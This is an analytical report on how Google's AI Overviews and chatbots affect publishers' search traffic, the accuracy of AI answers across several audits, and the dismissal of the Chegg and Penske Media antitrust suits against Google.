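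The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), one of two trade bodies that have published smaller falls, commissioned a study of eight large British publishing groups, with 10.8 billion page views across 147 domains. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports for the AOP that visits from Google Search fell 7.1% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second. The forecast in the title assumes the same percentage fall every quarter. By the third quarter of 2027, after ten such falls, 0.929<sup>10</sup>, or about 48%, of the traffic from the first quarter of 2025 would remain.

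A single quarter can't establish a trend. People search for different things in spring than in winter. Over the same three months, visits to sports pages rose 37% and visits to travel pages rose 22%, and AI is unlikely to have caused those increases. A comparison with spring 2024 would have removed most of the seasonal change. Four more quarters had passed by the time Reeves's article appeared in July 2026, but it doesn't check the forecast against them.

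The AOP's breakdown by format is more useful than its forecast. Visits to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, while visits to reviews fell 1% and visits to opinion pieces rose 4%. Overviews would produce this pattern, because a summary can replace instructions more easily than it can replace an opinion piece. The most extreme results, such as a 54% fall for food and drink how-tos and a 63% rise for news interviews, deserve less weight because, with so many combinations of topic and format, a few will show large changes by chance.

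Digital Content Next, an American trade body, compared its members' visits from Google Search over eight weeks in May and June 2025 with the same weeks a year earlier, which controls for seasonal changes. Kint (2025), in *Facts*, reports a median fall of 10%, with 7% for news companies and 14% for others. According to Digiday, the data came from 12 news companies and seven others, out of about 40 members. Members with losses to report had more reason to take part. Kint, the group's chief executive, used the figures to call for licensing payments and regulation of Google.

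Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on May 15, 2024, so they were already appearing during most of the earlier weeks in that survey and during Chartbeat's December 2024 baseline. Both comparisons therefore leave out any traffic already lost to overviews by then, and they include traffic changes from all other causes over the following year.

### What happens to click-through rates

Other figures measure how often people click a link when Google shows it. This click-through rate doesn't fall just because fewer people search, so it is a better guide to the effect of AI overviews, but it applies to a much smaller part of a publisher's traffic.

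The 58% figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells software for tracking search rankings. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that didn't. For both groups, it measured how the top result's click-through rate on desktop computers changed from December 2023, when Google's standard search had no overviews, to December 2025.

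| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% | −78% |
| Without one | 7.6% | 3.9% | −49% |

Law then made the same kind of calculation as the Wikipedia researchers. If the first group's rate had fallen only as much as the second's, it would have been 3.7%. It was 1.6%, which is 58% lower using unrounded figures. This difference is smaller for links in lower positions, falling to 19% for the tenth link.

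Google chooses which searches get an overview, so click rates for the two groups of terms could have diverged for other reasons. Law therefore writes only that an overview "correlates" with the lower rate. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release about the same study, instead says that overviews cause websites to lose 58% of their clicks. That figure is much too high for websites as a whole. The experiment suggests that it is about right for the top result, which received roughly half as many clicks when an overview appeared at the top of the page.

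On British desktop searches where Google showed an AI overview and a visible *Daily Mail* link, the *Mail*'s click-through rate was 2.79%. That was 89% lower than the 25.23% rate on searches without an overview where the *Mail* ranked in the top ten. The data covers June 18 to July 27, 2025, and comes from Authoritas, a search analytics company. The *Mail*'s owner, DMG Media, used it in *Proposed decision on the CMA's strategic market status investigation*, a submission asking Britain's Competition and Markets Authority to make Google pay for content in its answers.

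The searches with and without overviews were different searches made in the same weeks, and the comparison doesn't adjust for what people wanted. DMG says that many of its regular readers reach the site by typing "Daily Mail" into Google, perhaps with a topic such as "Meghan Markle". Almost all of them will click through, and Google rarely needs an overview to answer such searches. Google also says that it doesn't show overviews on news searches, though DMG found exceptions. Most searches by people who had already decided to read the *Mail* may therefore be in the group without overviews. If so, the gap between the two groups would be much larger than the effect of overviews.

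An example from the PPA, another publishers' trade body, avoids this problem because it covers a single search. A lifestyle magazine's article on getting rid of a household insect stayed on the first page of results, but its click-through rate fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year, an 88% drop. Losses of that size do happen to some pages, but the PPA was choosing cases to put before the regulator and had a strong incentive to pick a severe one.

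### How 5% and 89% can both be correct

The figures look contradictory mainly because headlines call all of them falls in traffic or clicks. They measure different things:

| Fall | What fell | Which searches | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*) | Search visits to English Wikipedia, May to December 2024 | All, in every country | The same articles in German and French |
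| 16% (the randomized experiment) | Clicks to outside sites per search, early 2026 | All, by American desktop users | The expected rate without overviews |
| 34% (Chartbeat) | Page views from Google Search, December 2025 | All that led to client sites | December 2024 |
| 58% (Law) | The top result's click-through rate, December 2025 | Desktop searches with an overview | A forecast based on searches without one |
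| 89% (DMG Media) | The *Daily Mail*'s click-through rate, summer 2025 | British desktop searches with an overview | Other searches in the same weeks |

In the *Mail*'s figures, the loss of clicks depends heavily on which searches are counted. DMG found overviews on nearly 14% of the 5,000 British search terms it tracked. If all those terms were equally popular and would otherwise have had the same click-through rate, the average rate would be 0.86 × 25.23% + 0.14 × 2.79%, or about 22.1%. That is 12% lower than with no overviews, even if overviews remove 89% of clicks wherever they appear.

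16% is the best of these estimates for the effect of overviews across all searches, because it comes from a randomized comparison and includes searches without an overview. A news site might lose less, since Google shows overviews less often for news searches, and a site full of how-to guides could lose much more.

### Other reasons why visits fell

A site's visits from search depend on how many people search for its subjects, how often and how prominently Google shows its pages, and how often people then click. Fewer people search when the news is dull or when they ask ChatGPT instead. A change to Google's ranking rules can push a site down the results page or off it. Google's AI Overviews mainly reduce how often people click.

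Chartbeat's 34% drop combines the effects of all of these causes. If overviews alone removed 16% of visits during 2025, other causes would have had to remove 21% of the remaining visits to bring the total drop to 34%. Overviews probably removed less than 16% that year, because Google was already showing them in December 2024.

The effect of Google's AI overviews on news traffic is hard to separate from the effect of its ranking changes because the two overlap. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 large news sites and found that search visits held steady until May 2024 and then declined. But that August, Google both expanded overviews and made a broad change to its rankings. According to PPC Land, an earlier draft of the paper estimated that news traffic fell by about 13% after August relative to large shopping sites. This comparison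 accounts for trends that affect the whole web, but the ranking change may have affected news and shopping sites differently.

Clicks have also fallen on searches that have no overview. In Law's data, the top result lost about half its click-through rate on those searches in two years. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found a 41% fall in one year, and the cause is unclear, according to the UCLA Anderson Review article. Law mentions other features Google has added, such as maps and boxes of news stories. The decline on searches without overviews is a reason to distrust any estimate that attributes the whole fall in clicks since 2023 to overviews.

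Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to news sites, which don't come through a search engine or another site, were already declining before overviews launched in May 2024, while visits from search held up. People may have lost interest in the news or started asking chatbots about it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that a small but growing share of the public gets news directly from chatbots.

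Publishers may have added slightly to their losses by asking AI companies not to crawl their sites. About three quarters of the sites that Zhao and Berman followed did so, mostly during 2023, and their traffic was about 7% lower in the six weeks afterward than that of sites that had not yet done so. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots then mentioned those publishers less, so fewer people thought of visiting. That effect seems large for six weeks at a time when few people got news from chatbots. The estimate based only on human browsing is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and after about 20 weeks the other estimates aren't either.

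The best evidence on people moving from search to chatbots is old. Padilla, Lam and colleagues tracked 2,041 Americans who began using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Bard in the tools' first year. These people searched as much as before for about five months, then their searches fell by 21.7%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They asked search engines far fewer questions but kept using them to find particular sites. If half of all searchers cut back that much, total searches would fall by about 11%. Today's chatbots are far better and could draw people away faster, although Google says its total searches are still growing.

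### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots send some readers to publishers, but far too few to replace those lost from search. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT rose by more than 200% between December 2024 and December 2025, but that all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of page views in data through February 2026. Its client sites averaged 7.19 billion page views a week in 2025, so chatbots supplied fewer than about 72 million a week.

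The true number may be somewhat higher. Chartbeat can identify a visit from ChatGPT only if the browser passes on where the reader came from, which often doesn't happen when a link is opened in an app. Chartbeat puts visits without this information in the same category as those from emails and private messages. That category grew from 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026, and some of the growth could come from chatbot apps.

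Practical pages get the most chatbot traffic. Home and garden sites averaged 10.6 chatbot page views per article and health sites 8.6, compared with 4.8 for news. Practical pages are also the easiest to replace with an AI answer, so a gardening site may be gaining readers from ChatGPT while losing many more from Google.

Other sources of traffic have made up for more of the loss. Total page views across Chartbeat's network fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. On news sites, the share of page views that came from clicks within the same site rose from about 38% to 41%. If total page views on news sites also fell 6%, page views from these clicks grew by less than 2%, and much of the increase in their share came from the smaller total.

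### Whether fewer visits mean less new content

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a typical news page earns $9 to $31 from advertising per thousand views. At that rate, an advertising-funded site that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would earn $0.9 million to $3.1 million less a month. It is harder to establish whether publishers then produce less.

Business Insider is the most cited case. Its search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it then cut 21% of its staff. UCLA Anderson Review presents the cuts as a result of the lost traffic. That is plausible, but the period begins seven months before ChatGPT came out and two years before Google's AI Overviews, so AI may have caused only part of the loss. The same article cites a Bloomberg report about businesses whose owners Google invited to a summit for web creators in October 2024. At least three of those businesses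 have since shut down, but small businesses close for many reasons, and nobody has compared these with similar sites that depended less on search.

Hiring data show no collapse in demand for journalists. Zhao and Berman found that the share of publishers' job advertisements that were for writers and editors rose after ChatGPT's release. But they compared editorial jobs with other jobs at the same companies, so a publisher that cut both equally would show no change. Job advertisements also don't record layoffs. The same data show overall hiring falling since the pandemic, so the share rose partly because publishers cut back on other staff first.

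The amount of text on news sites may have shrunk a little. Relative to shopping sites, the number of article and section elements in news pages' code fell by about 31% after ChatGPT's release, while the number of buttons, forms and other interactive elements rose by 68%. A redesign can change those counts without anyone writing less, and the fall in article elements is not quite statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a separate count, Zhao and Berman also found a moderate decline in web addresses for articles. This is weak evidence that publishers wrote less, but it is evidence against the idea that they responded to AI by publishing far more articles.

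On Wikipedia, losing readers could reduce editing by making contributors less motivated, rather than by reducing revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that people contribute more when they have a larger audience, but they didn't measure editing themselves. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the recent, popular articles most similar to ChatGPT's writing lost more readers than the others. They found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less. A 5% fall in search visits could therefore reduce editing somewhat, but no one has shown that it did.

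The strongest causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where questions fell faster than on similar platforms after ChatGPT's release. But this drop is a poor guide to how fast or how far news might decline, because Stack Overflow's visitors write its content. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of posting there, the site immediately loses a question. A newspaper that loses visits publishes less only if the lost income eventually leads editors to commission less.

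Reddit, where visitors also write the content, seems to have gained activity instead. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), who found that Reddit communities exposed to overviews gained comments and commenters. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and overviews cite it often. Because it doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results, these citations may bring in people who would not otherwise have found it. Wikipedia is also among the most cited sources, but it already ranked near the top for many searches and had more visits to lose.

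## Whether the answers serve users as well as the sources do

A user who doesn't visit a publisher's page loses nothing if the answer already contained what they would have learned there. But an answer can state things its sources don't support, or leave out something the user needed. Auditors have measured unsupported statements fairly well, at least for AI Overviews. They know much less about omissions, such as a missing warning, because these are harder to count.

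### How the largest audit sampled searches

Xu and colleagues took the queries for their audit from Google Trends, a public page that lists searches with high or rising interest. Each day, their program collected the trending searches in 19 categories and ran each one on Google from a computer in Northern Virginia, using a browser with no history. It saved the first page of results and, if there was an overview, the overview and the text of the pages it cited.

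Sports made up 51.4% of these searches and health only 0.5%, because everyday medical questions, such as a parent's question about a rash, don't trend. The audit is therefore a better guide to how overviews handle events than to how they handle medical advice. Overviews appeared on 3.5% of searches about beauty and fashion and 46.1% of those about hobbies and leisure. They appeared on only 7.5% of political searches but 26.6% of health searches, so Google doesn't limit overviews on every sensitive subject.

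Google showed an overview for 84.3% of searches that began with "how", compared with 47.9% of those that began with "who". Overviews are thus most common on questions that call for an explanation, where a summary can leave out more context.

### Which sources overviews cite

The median overview cited eight pages. The researchers measured the quality of these pages with a published scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 on this scale and Facebook about 0.4. Cited pages averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for links on the first page of results. Much of the gap comes from social media and video sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

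That comparison is too favorable to overviews, because people mostly click near the top of the page. The first scored link averaged 0.78, slightly better than the overview's sources for the same searches. A user who would have opened the top result therefore gets slightly weaker sources from an overview, although one who would have scrolled far down gets much better ones. The scale also has no rating for about 40% of the citations and half of the first-page links. In an earlier study, Aral, Li and Zuo sorted sites into broad classes and found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did.

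The audit's figure of 50.6% for cited pages with display advertising is a minimum, because the program looked for page elements on a list used by ad blockers and counted all social media pages as ad-free without opening them. The share ranged from 63% in hobbies and leisure to 27% in travel and transport. Some users will be glad to skip those ads, though the ads help pay for the pages. Google's own sponsored results appeared on only 2.2% of the results pages with overviews, but few trending searches are about shopping.

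Overviews also change a lot from day to day. When the same search produced an overview on two different dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the two lists of sources shared, on average, about 16% of their combined links. Some of this change is appropriate because trending stories develop, but a user who goes back to check an answer may find a different one.

### Checking a claim against its source

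To check an overview, the researchers had a language model split it into single facts and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. For example, one overview said that Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight in April 2026, "orbits the Moon". The model labeled this claim incorrect because, according to a page the overview cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Someone who read only the overview could not have spotted the mistake.

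| Result of the check | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the audit's headline figure of 11.0% of claims unsupported. The average overview contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 were unsupported. No claims were unsupported in 41.9% of overviews, while more than half were in 2.7%.

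The model seems to have applied its labels well. Two people rechecked 100 of them and agreed with 98. But the program didn't read social media or video pages, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every such claim, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them. The true rate is probably between 5% and 11%. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from their sources. The methods differ, but overviews appear to do considerably better.

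A supported claim can still be false, since an overview that accurately repeats a false claim from its source passes the check. The audit also leaves out most of what a user might act on, because the researchers told the model to skip advice, instructions and recommendations. In an overview about lawn weeds, the audit would check whether a product contains a certain chemical but not whether to spray it in April. Health had the highest score of any category, with 94.8% of claims supported, but that score also excludes advice.

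### Advice for parents

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined advice by entering 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care into Google on April 8 and 9, 2025. The questions came from records of real Bing searches, though 471 were variants written to test whether hopeful or worried wording changed the answer. The wording made no clear difference to the tone of the overviews.

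Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions. On 322 results pages, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, the older kind of answer box that quotes a single site. The researchers compared the two by hand and found that they conflicted 32.3% of the time:

- 18.7% gave different numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts.
- 11.8% differed in some other way, such as the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk sound.
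- 1.8%, or about six pages, gave opposite answers.

In one pair of opposite answers, the overview described feta as potentially unsafe during pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta from unpasteurized milk can carry *Listeria*, which can cause a miscarriage, so the overview gave the safer answer.

Other conflicts are slight. For a question about when babies can start cereal, the overview's answer was around six months, while the snippet's was that a child of seven or eight months can eat various foods, including cereal. These answers can both be true. The 32.3% therefore overstates how often a parent would be misled, and it isn't an error rate for either box, since the study compared the boxes with each other.

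Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets suggested asking a doctor or another health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning but acknowledge that there is no standard for which answers need such advice. An answer about baby acne usually doesn't need it, but one about taking Alka-Seltzer while pregnant probably does, because Alka-Seltzer contains aspirin.

Google also appears to screen overviews after writing them. The researchers found 157 overviews that were in the code of results pages but hidden from users. About 16% of these were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google has released newer Gemini models since April 2025, so the errors and the screening may have changed.

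### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest recent test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 responses, and Gemini did worst, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

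Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that researchers found significant issues in 45% of responses and sourcing problems in 31%. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) says the chatbots misrepresented the news 45% of the time, which overstates the finding because the 45% also includes answers with correct facts and a bad citation. The two figures imply that at least 14% of responses had a significant problem of another kind, which is still a lot for a news service.

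The heise online article *European Broadcasting Union* reports that the assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of the time, so they probably answered some questions for which they had poor material. It also reports that 42% of surveyed adults would trust the original news outlet less after seeing an error in an AI answer about its reporting. A broadcaster can therefore lose some of its reputation as well as the visit. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences and want regulators to act, which gives them a reason to grade the answers strictly.

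OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, so 45% is not a current error rate. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026.

Chatbots did better in a newer and much smaller test. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood. Overall, chatbots challenged false claims more often than search engines did. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI summaries above search results did less well than chatbots but still challenged false claims most of the time.

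Questions with false premises favor chatbots, which can say that the premise is wrong, while a list of links can only include a page that says so. People do type false premises into search boxes, so the advantage is real, but it may not extend to subtler failures. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgment, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

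### Where the links lead

A wrong answer does less harm if the user can easily reach the source. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page. The overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, with 5.5% of citations. Google owns YouTube, so a user who follows one of those links stays on a Google site. But overviews cite social and video platforms far less than ordinary results do, so this doesn't show that Google favors its own site.

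Links within the text of an overview can lead to more Google results instead of a source. In Zyppy's search about Milwaukee's power tools, even the link labeled "Warranty Process" did this, so a reader who expected Milwaukee's own terms had to choose another link before checking anything. A link to a search can help with an unfamiliar term, but on a factual claim it looks like evidence without providing any. The audit counted citations, not these links, so it can't show how common they are.

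Citations can also point to the wrong place. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news. Britain has since required Google to attribute its sources.

Even a correct link helps only people who open it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Citations in overviews also drew few clicks in the randomized experiment. Most readers who meet an unsupported claim will therefore never discover that it is unsupported.

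### What users gain

An overview spares people from opening several pages to find one sentence. Hu and colleagues rated 96.6% of overviews highly relevant to what the user asked, compared with 88.7% of featured snippets, the older answer boxes. A chatbot can also put a technical page into plain language and explain any part the reader still doesn't follow.

Overviews may most help people who can't judge ten links for themselves. In the baby-care searches, shops and social media made up 35% of ordinary links to the most common sites, but only 17% of such links in overviews. A parent who can't tell a clinic's page from a shop's is probably better off with the overview's selection. These people are also the most exposed to the overview's mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who type full questions, and so see more overviews, tend to know less about the subject and rely more on the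 answer.

There is little evidence on how much time direct answers save. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which direct answers on the results page reduced search effort and improved satisfaction. But satisfaction didn't change when the 2026 experiment removed overviews, so users probably save little time on a typical search.

It is also unclear whether answer engines help people make better decisions. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Whether that influence helps or harms people depends on whether the summary is right. Earlier research on featured snippets found that an answer box can lead people to overestimate how trustworthy its information is.

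The experiments suggest a tradeoff in learning between covering more material and understanding it better. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), some participants used generative AI to steer their academic searches, while others did more of the writing themselves. When both groups summarized what they had learned, the AI group mentioned more concepts, and the other group drew more connections between concepts. The AI group felt more knowledgeable and interested, while the other group felt more certain of what they understood. Both groups were searching, so this is only indirect evidence about reading an overview instead of a source page.

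*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) made a closer comparison with 20 students. Each studied how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The paper concludes that richer interactions with a chatbot may not yet lead to better learning. With only 20 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

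*Althea* (2026) tests whether people keep what they gain from an AI tool once it is gone. Some participants checked claims with AI help while others searched for themselves, and both groups judged claims again later. The paper describes a tradeoff between checking facts with AI and learning how to check them. This tradeoff matters little to someone who wants a single date, but it matters more to a student or a voter, who will face many more claims than they can ask about.

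### When a short answer is enough

Whether to open the source depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Suppose that opening the right page and finding the passage takes a minute, and that a claim has a 2.7% chance of contradicting a cited page, the average in the audit. A user who checked 37 claims would spend 37 minutes and find about one error. Checking is then worthwhile if acting on that error would do more harm than losing 37 minutes. For most people, an error about the starting time of a sports event would do less harm than that, and an error about an infection during pregnancy could do far more.

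This calculation covers only errors that the source would reveal. The page may also contain something that a correct answer leaves out:

| Question | Is a short answer enough? | What the page adds |
|---|---|---|
| When does the NFL draft start? | Yes | Almost nothing |
| How long does baby acne last? | Usually | Signs that it may be something else |
| Is feta safe during pregnancy? | Only if it mentions unpasteurized milk | Other foods to avoid, and the reasons |
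| Are schools closed tomorrow? | Only if it is up to date | The district's latest notice |
| Does this drill have a lifetime warranty? | Not if the user may need to claim | The exact terms and exclusions |
| Which herbicide should I use? | Rarely | Test results, and which grasses it harms |
| Who shelled the monastery? | For the basic fact | The evidence, and who gathered it |
| How does the power grid work? | For a first idea | Detail that the reader has to connect for themselves |

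Questions near the top of the table have the same answer for everyone. Further down, the right answer depends on the user's circumstances, or the user needs to see the evidence to know how far to trust the answer. A question's subject alone doesn't determine which kind it is. Baby acne and feta are both health questions, but a mistake about feta could be much more serious.

The material an answer is based on can also be incomplete. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested summaries in a social science search engine, where the model received only the titles, abstracts and keywords of the top five results. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what a field studies, but one who wants to rely on a finding has to open the paper, because the sample and methods are often described only there.

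Users often can't tell in advance which kind of question they have. Someone who asks about feta may not know that pasteurization matters, and so has no reason to look it up. An overview that states this condition in its first sentence helps that person more than a bare "yes" with eight links.

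## The American antitrust suits by Chegg and Penske Media

In August 2024, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. The ruling seemed to give publishers who lose visits to AI Overviews an advantage in American courts. Chegg, an online education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, tried to build on it with lawsuits in 2025. Both argued that Google was using its monopoly to get their content for AI answers without paying. Mehta dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026, mainly because neither company had described an actual agreement with Google.

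### What the search monopoly case left out

The government's case was about rival search engines, not websites. Fortune (2025) reports that Mehta found Google had abused its position by paying device makers such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. Google had 89.2% of the general search market, and 94.9% on mobile devices, according to PPC Land (2026). American law lets a company have a monopoly but not gain or keep one by shutting out competitors.

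In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta declined to break up Google but required it to change its contracts and share some search data. The remedies did not give publishers the right they wanted to keep their pages out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results. EMARKETER's *Google faces first major publisher lawsuit over AI Overviews* reports publishers' complaint that the remedies did nothing about AI Overviews.

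*Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Kint, of the trade body Digital Content Next, later said publishers brought their own suits because the government's case had not addressed the harm to them. That explanation fits Penske, which sued ten days after the remedies decision, but Chegg had sued more than six months before it.

### What Chegg and Penske alleged

Both companies described an old exchange in which publishers let Google copy their pages in return for visitors. According to Claims Journal (2025), Chegg said Google had begun to coerce publishers into letting it use the same pages for overviews, which bring fewer visitors. Penske called the old exchange a "fundamental bargain". According to Outlook Business, Penske said the only practical way to stop the new use was to leave Google Search, which would be "devastating".

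Publishers face that choice because Google uses one crawler for both search and its AI features. Penske's lawyers quoted the chief executive of People Inc., another publisher: "If we block them, we then block search also."

A single publisher also has little leverage over Google. In a similar suit, two newspaper companies alleged that Google supplies 95% of the visits that news sites get from search. A newspaper that left Google's search results would lose nearly all of those visits, while Google would lose one site among millions. Google would be hurt if most publishers left together, but antitrust law restricts competitors from organizing boycotts.

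Chegg would have had more trouble than Penske in blaming overviews for its losses. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive already called himself the "poster child" for companies that AI had hurt on the stock market in 2023, about a year before overviews launched in the United States. By then students could ask ChatGPT for help instead. A trial would have had to separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of overviews, but neither case reached trial.

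### The legal theories

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement between at least two parties. Section 2 bans monopolizing a market or attempting to, which a company can do alone. Antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | The publishers' version |
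|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | A powerful seller agrees to supply one thing only if the buyer supplies another, and this harms competition | Google gives search visits only to publishers who also supply content for AI answers |
| Tying | There are two separate products, and the seller forces buyers of one to take the other | Google forces AI Overviews on people who use its search engine |
| Monopoly maintenance | A company has monopoly power and keeps it by improper means | Free content protects Google's search engine from AI rivals |
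| Leveraging and attempted monopolization | A company uses improper means and comes dangerously close to a monopoly in a second market | Google uses its power in search to take over online publishing |
| Unjust enrichment, under state law | A company keeps a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying | Google profits from articles it didn't pay for |

Both suits centered on reciprocal dealing. In the case of the gardening site that pays someone to test herbicides, the theory is that Google offers the site visits from search on the condition that Google may also write answers from the test results. Penske Media (2026) called this a "coercive agreement" in its brief. If several strong search engines competed for the site's pages, the owner could choose one that paid for AI use or didn't require it.

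Tying fits the gardening site owner's situation less well. A garden center that sold mowers only to people who also bought its fertilizer would be tying, because customers would have to buy both. The gardening site gets only visits from Google and gives up something in return. Penske also described the tie from the searcher's side, saying that Google effectively forces overviews on everyone who searches.

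For the other theories, Penske defined several markets besides search: visits from search, online publishing, and content for training, grounding and republishing. It argued that Google was so powerful as a buyer of content that it could set the price at zero. OpenAI and other AI companies have agreed to pay some publishers, so getting content for free would give Google an advantage it hadn't earned by making a better product.

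### How Google replied

Google's main defense was that overviews improve search. It told the court in July 2025 that Chegg was complaining about features that "more efficiently provide users with the information they seek", according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss Chegg's US amended antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025). Penske answered that a change to a product can still be illegal, and that the court couldn't decide whether overviews were an improvement without hearing evidence. The experiment that hid overviews came after this exchange. It found users equally satisfied with and without them, which would not have settled the dispute.

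Google also argued that it has no duty to do business on a publisher's terms. The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reports Google's position that it doesn't sell or guarantee search traffic, because users decide what to click. Penske replied that it was challenging the conditions Google attached to listing its pages, and wasn't asking the court to make Google do business with it.

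Google could be free to refuse to list a site yet barred from listing it on worse terms, because the two can have different effects. If Google dropped thousands of useful sites, its results would get worse and some users would leave, whereas keeping the sites but demanding an extra permission avoids those losses and gives it material for another product. Penske also relied on an exception to the usual freedom to refuse to deal, which covers a company that deals with another voluntarily for a long time and then changes the terms to its own advantage.

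Google said that publishers who dislike the terms can leave the index at any time, according to BitDegree's *Google Pushes to End Publisher Lawsuit Over AI Search Summaries*. In a filing summarized in MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing Chegg's US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025), Google added that it still listed Chegg's pages and called this a "costless benefit" to Chegg. The freedom to leave is of little practical use, since Google's own 2019 experiment suggests that news publishers lose much of their traffic even when they lose only their text previews.

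Google's best argument was that publishers' losses are not the same as harm to competition. A publisher can license one article to any number of AI companies, and Google's use of it doesn't stop the others from using it. Penske itself described a booming market for such licenses in its complaint.

### Why Mehta dismissed the suits

In May 2026, Mehta turned down the two companies' request for a hearing and said he would schedule one if he needed it, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument* (2026). Google had asked him to dismiss the cases before either side gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. Mehta therefore made no finding about how many visits overviews take, and better traffic data would not have saved the suits.

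The reciprocal-dealing claims failed because the judge found no agreement. Google had argued since 2025 that both companies' claims lacked this basic element (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). In March 2026, Google rejected Penske's account as "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" (MLex, 2026, *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims*).

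Mehta agreed with Google. He wrote that the companies had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their content available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, calling it "simply how a general search engine works" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). Schwartz reports that the complaints contained no negotiated terms, no commitments and no messages in which the two sides agreed to anything.

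The other claims failed for different reasons. 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, reports that the tying theory failed because there was no separate product, and that Mehta found the market in the attempted-monopolization claim too vague. Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, writes that neither company made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its search monopoly. Mehta did not examine the state-law claims, so he left open whether Google's gain is unjust under state law.

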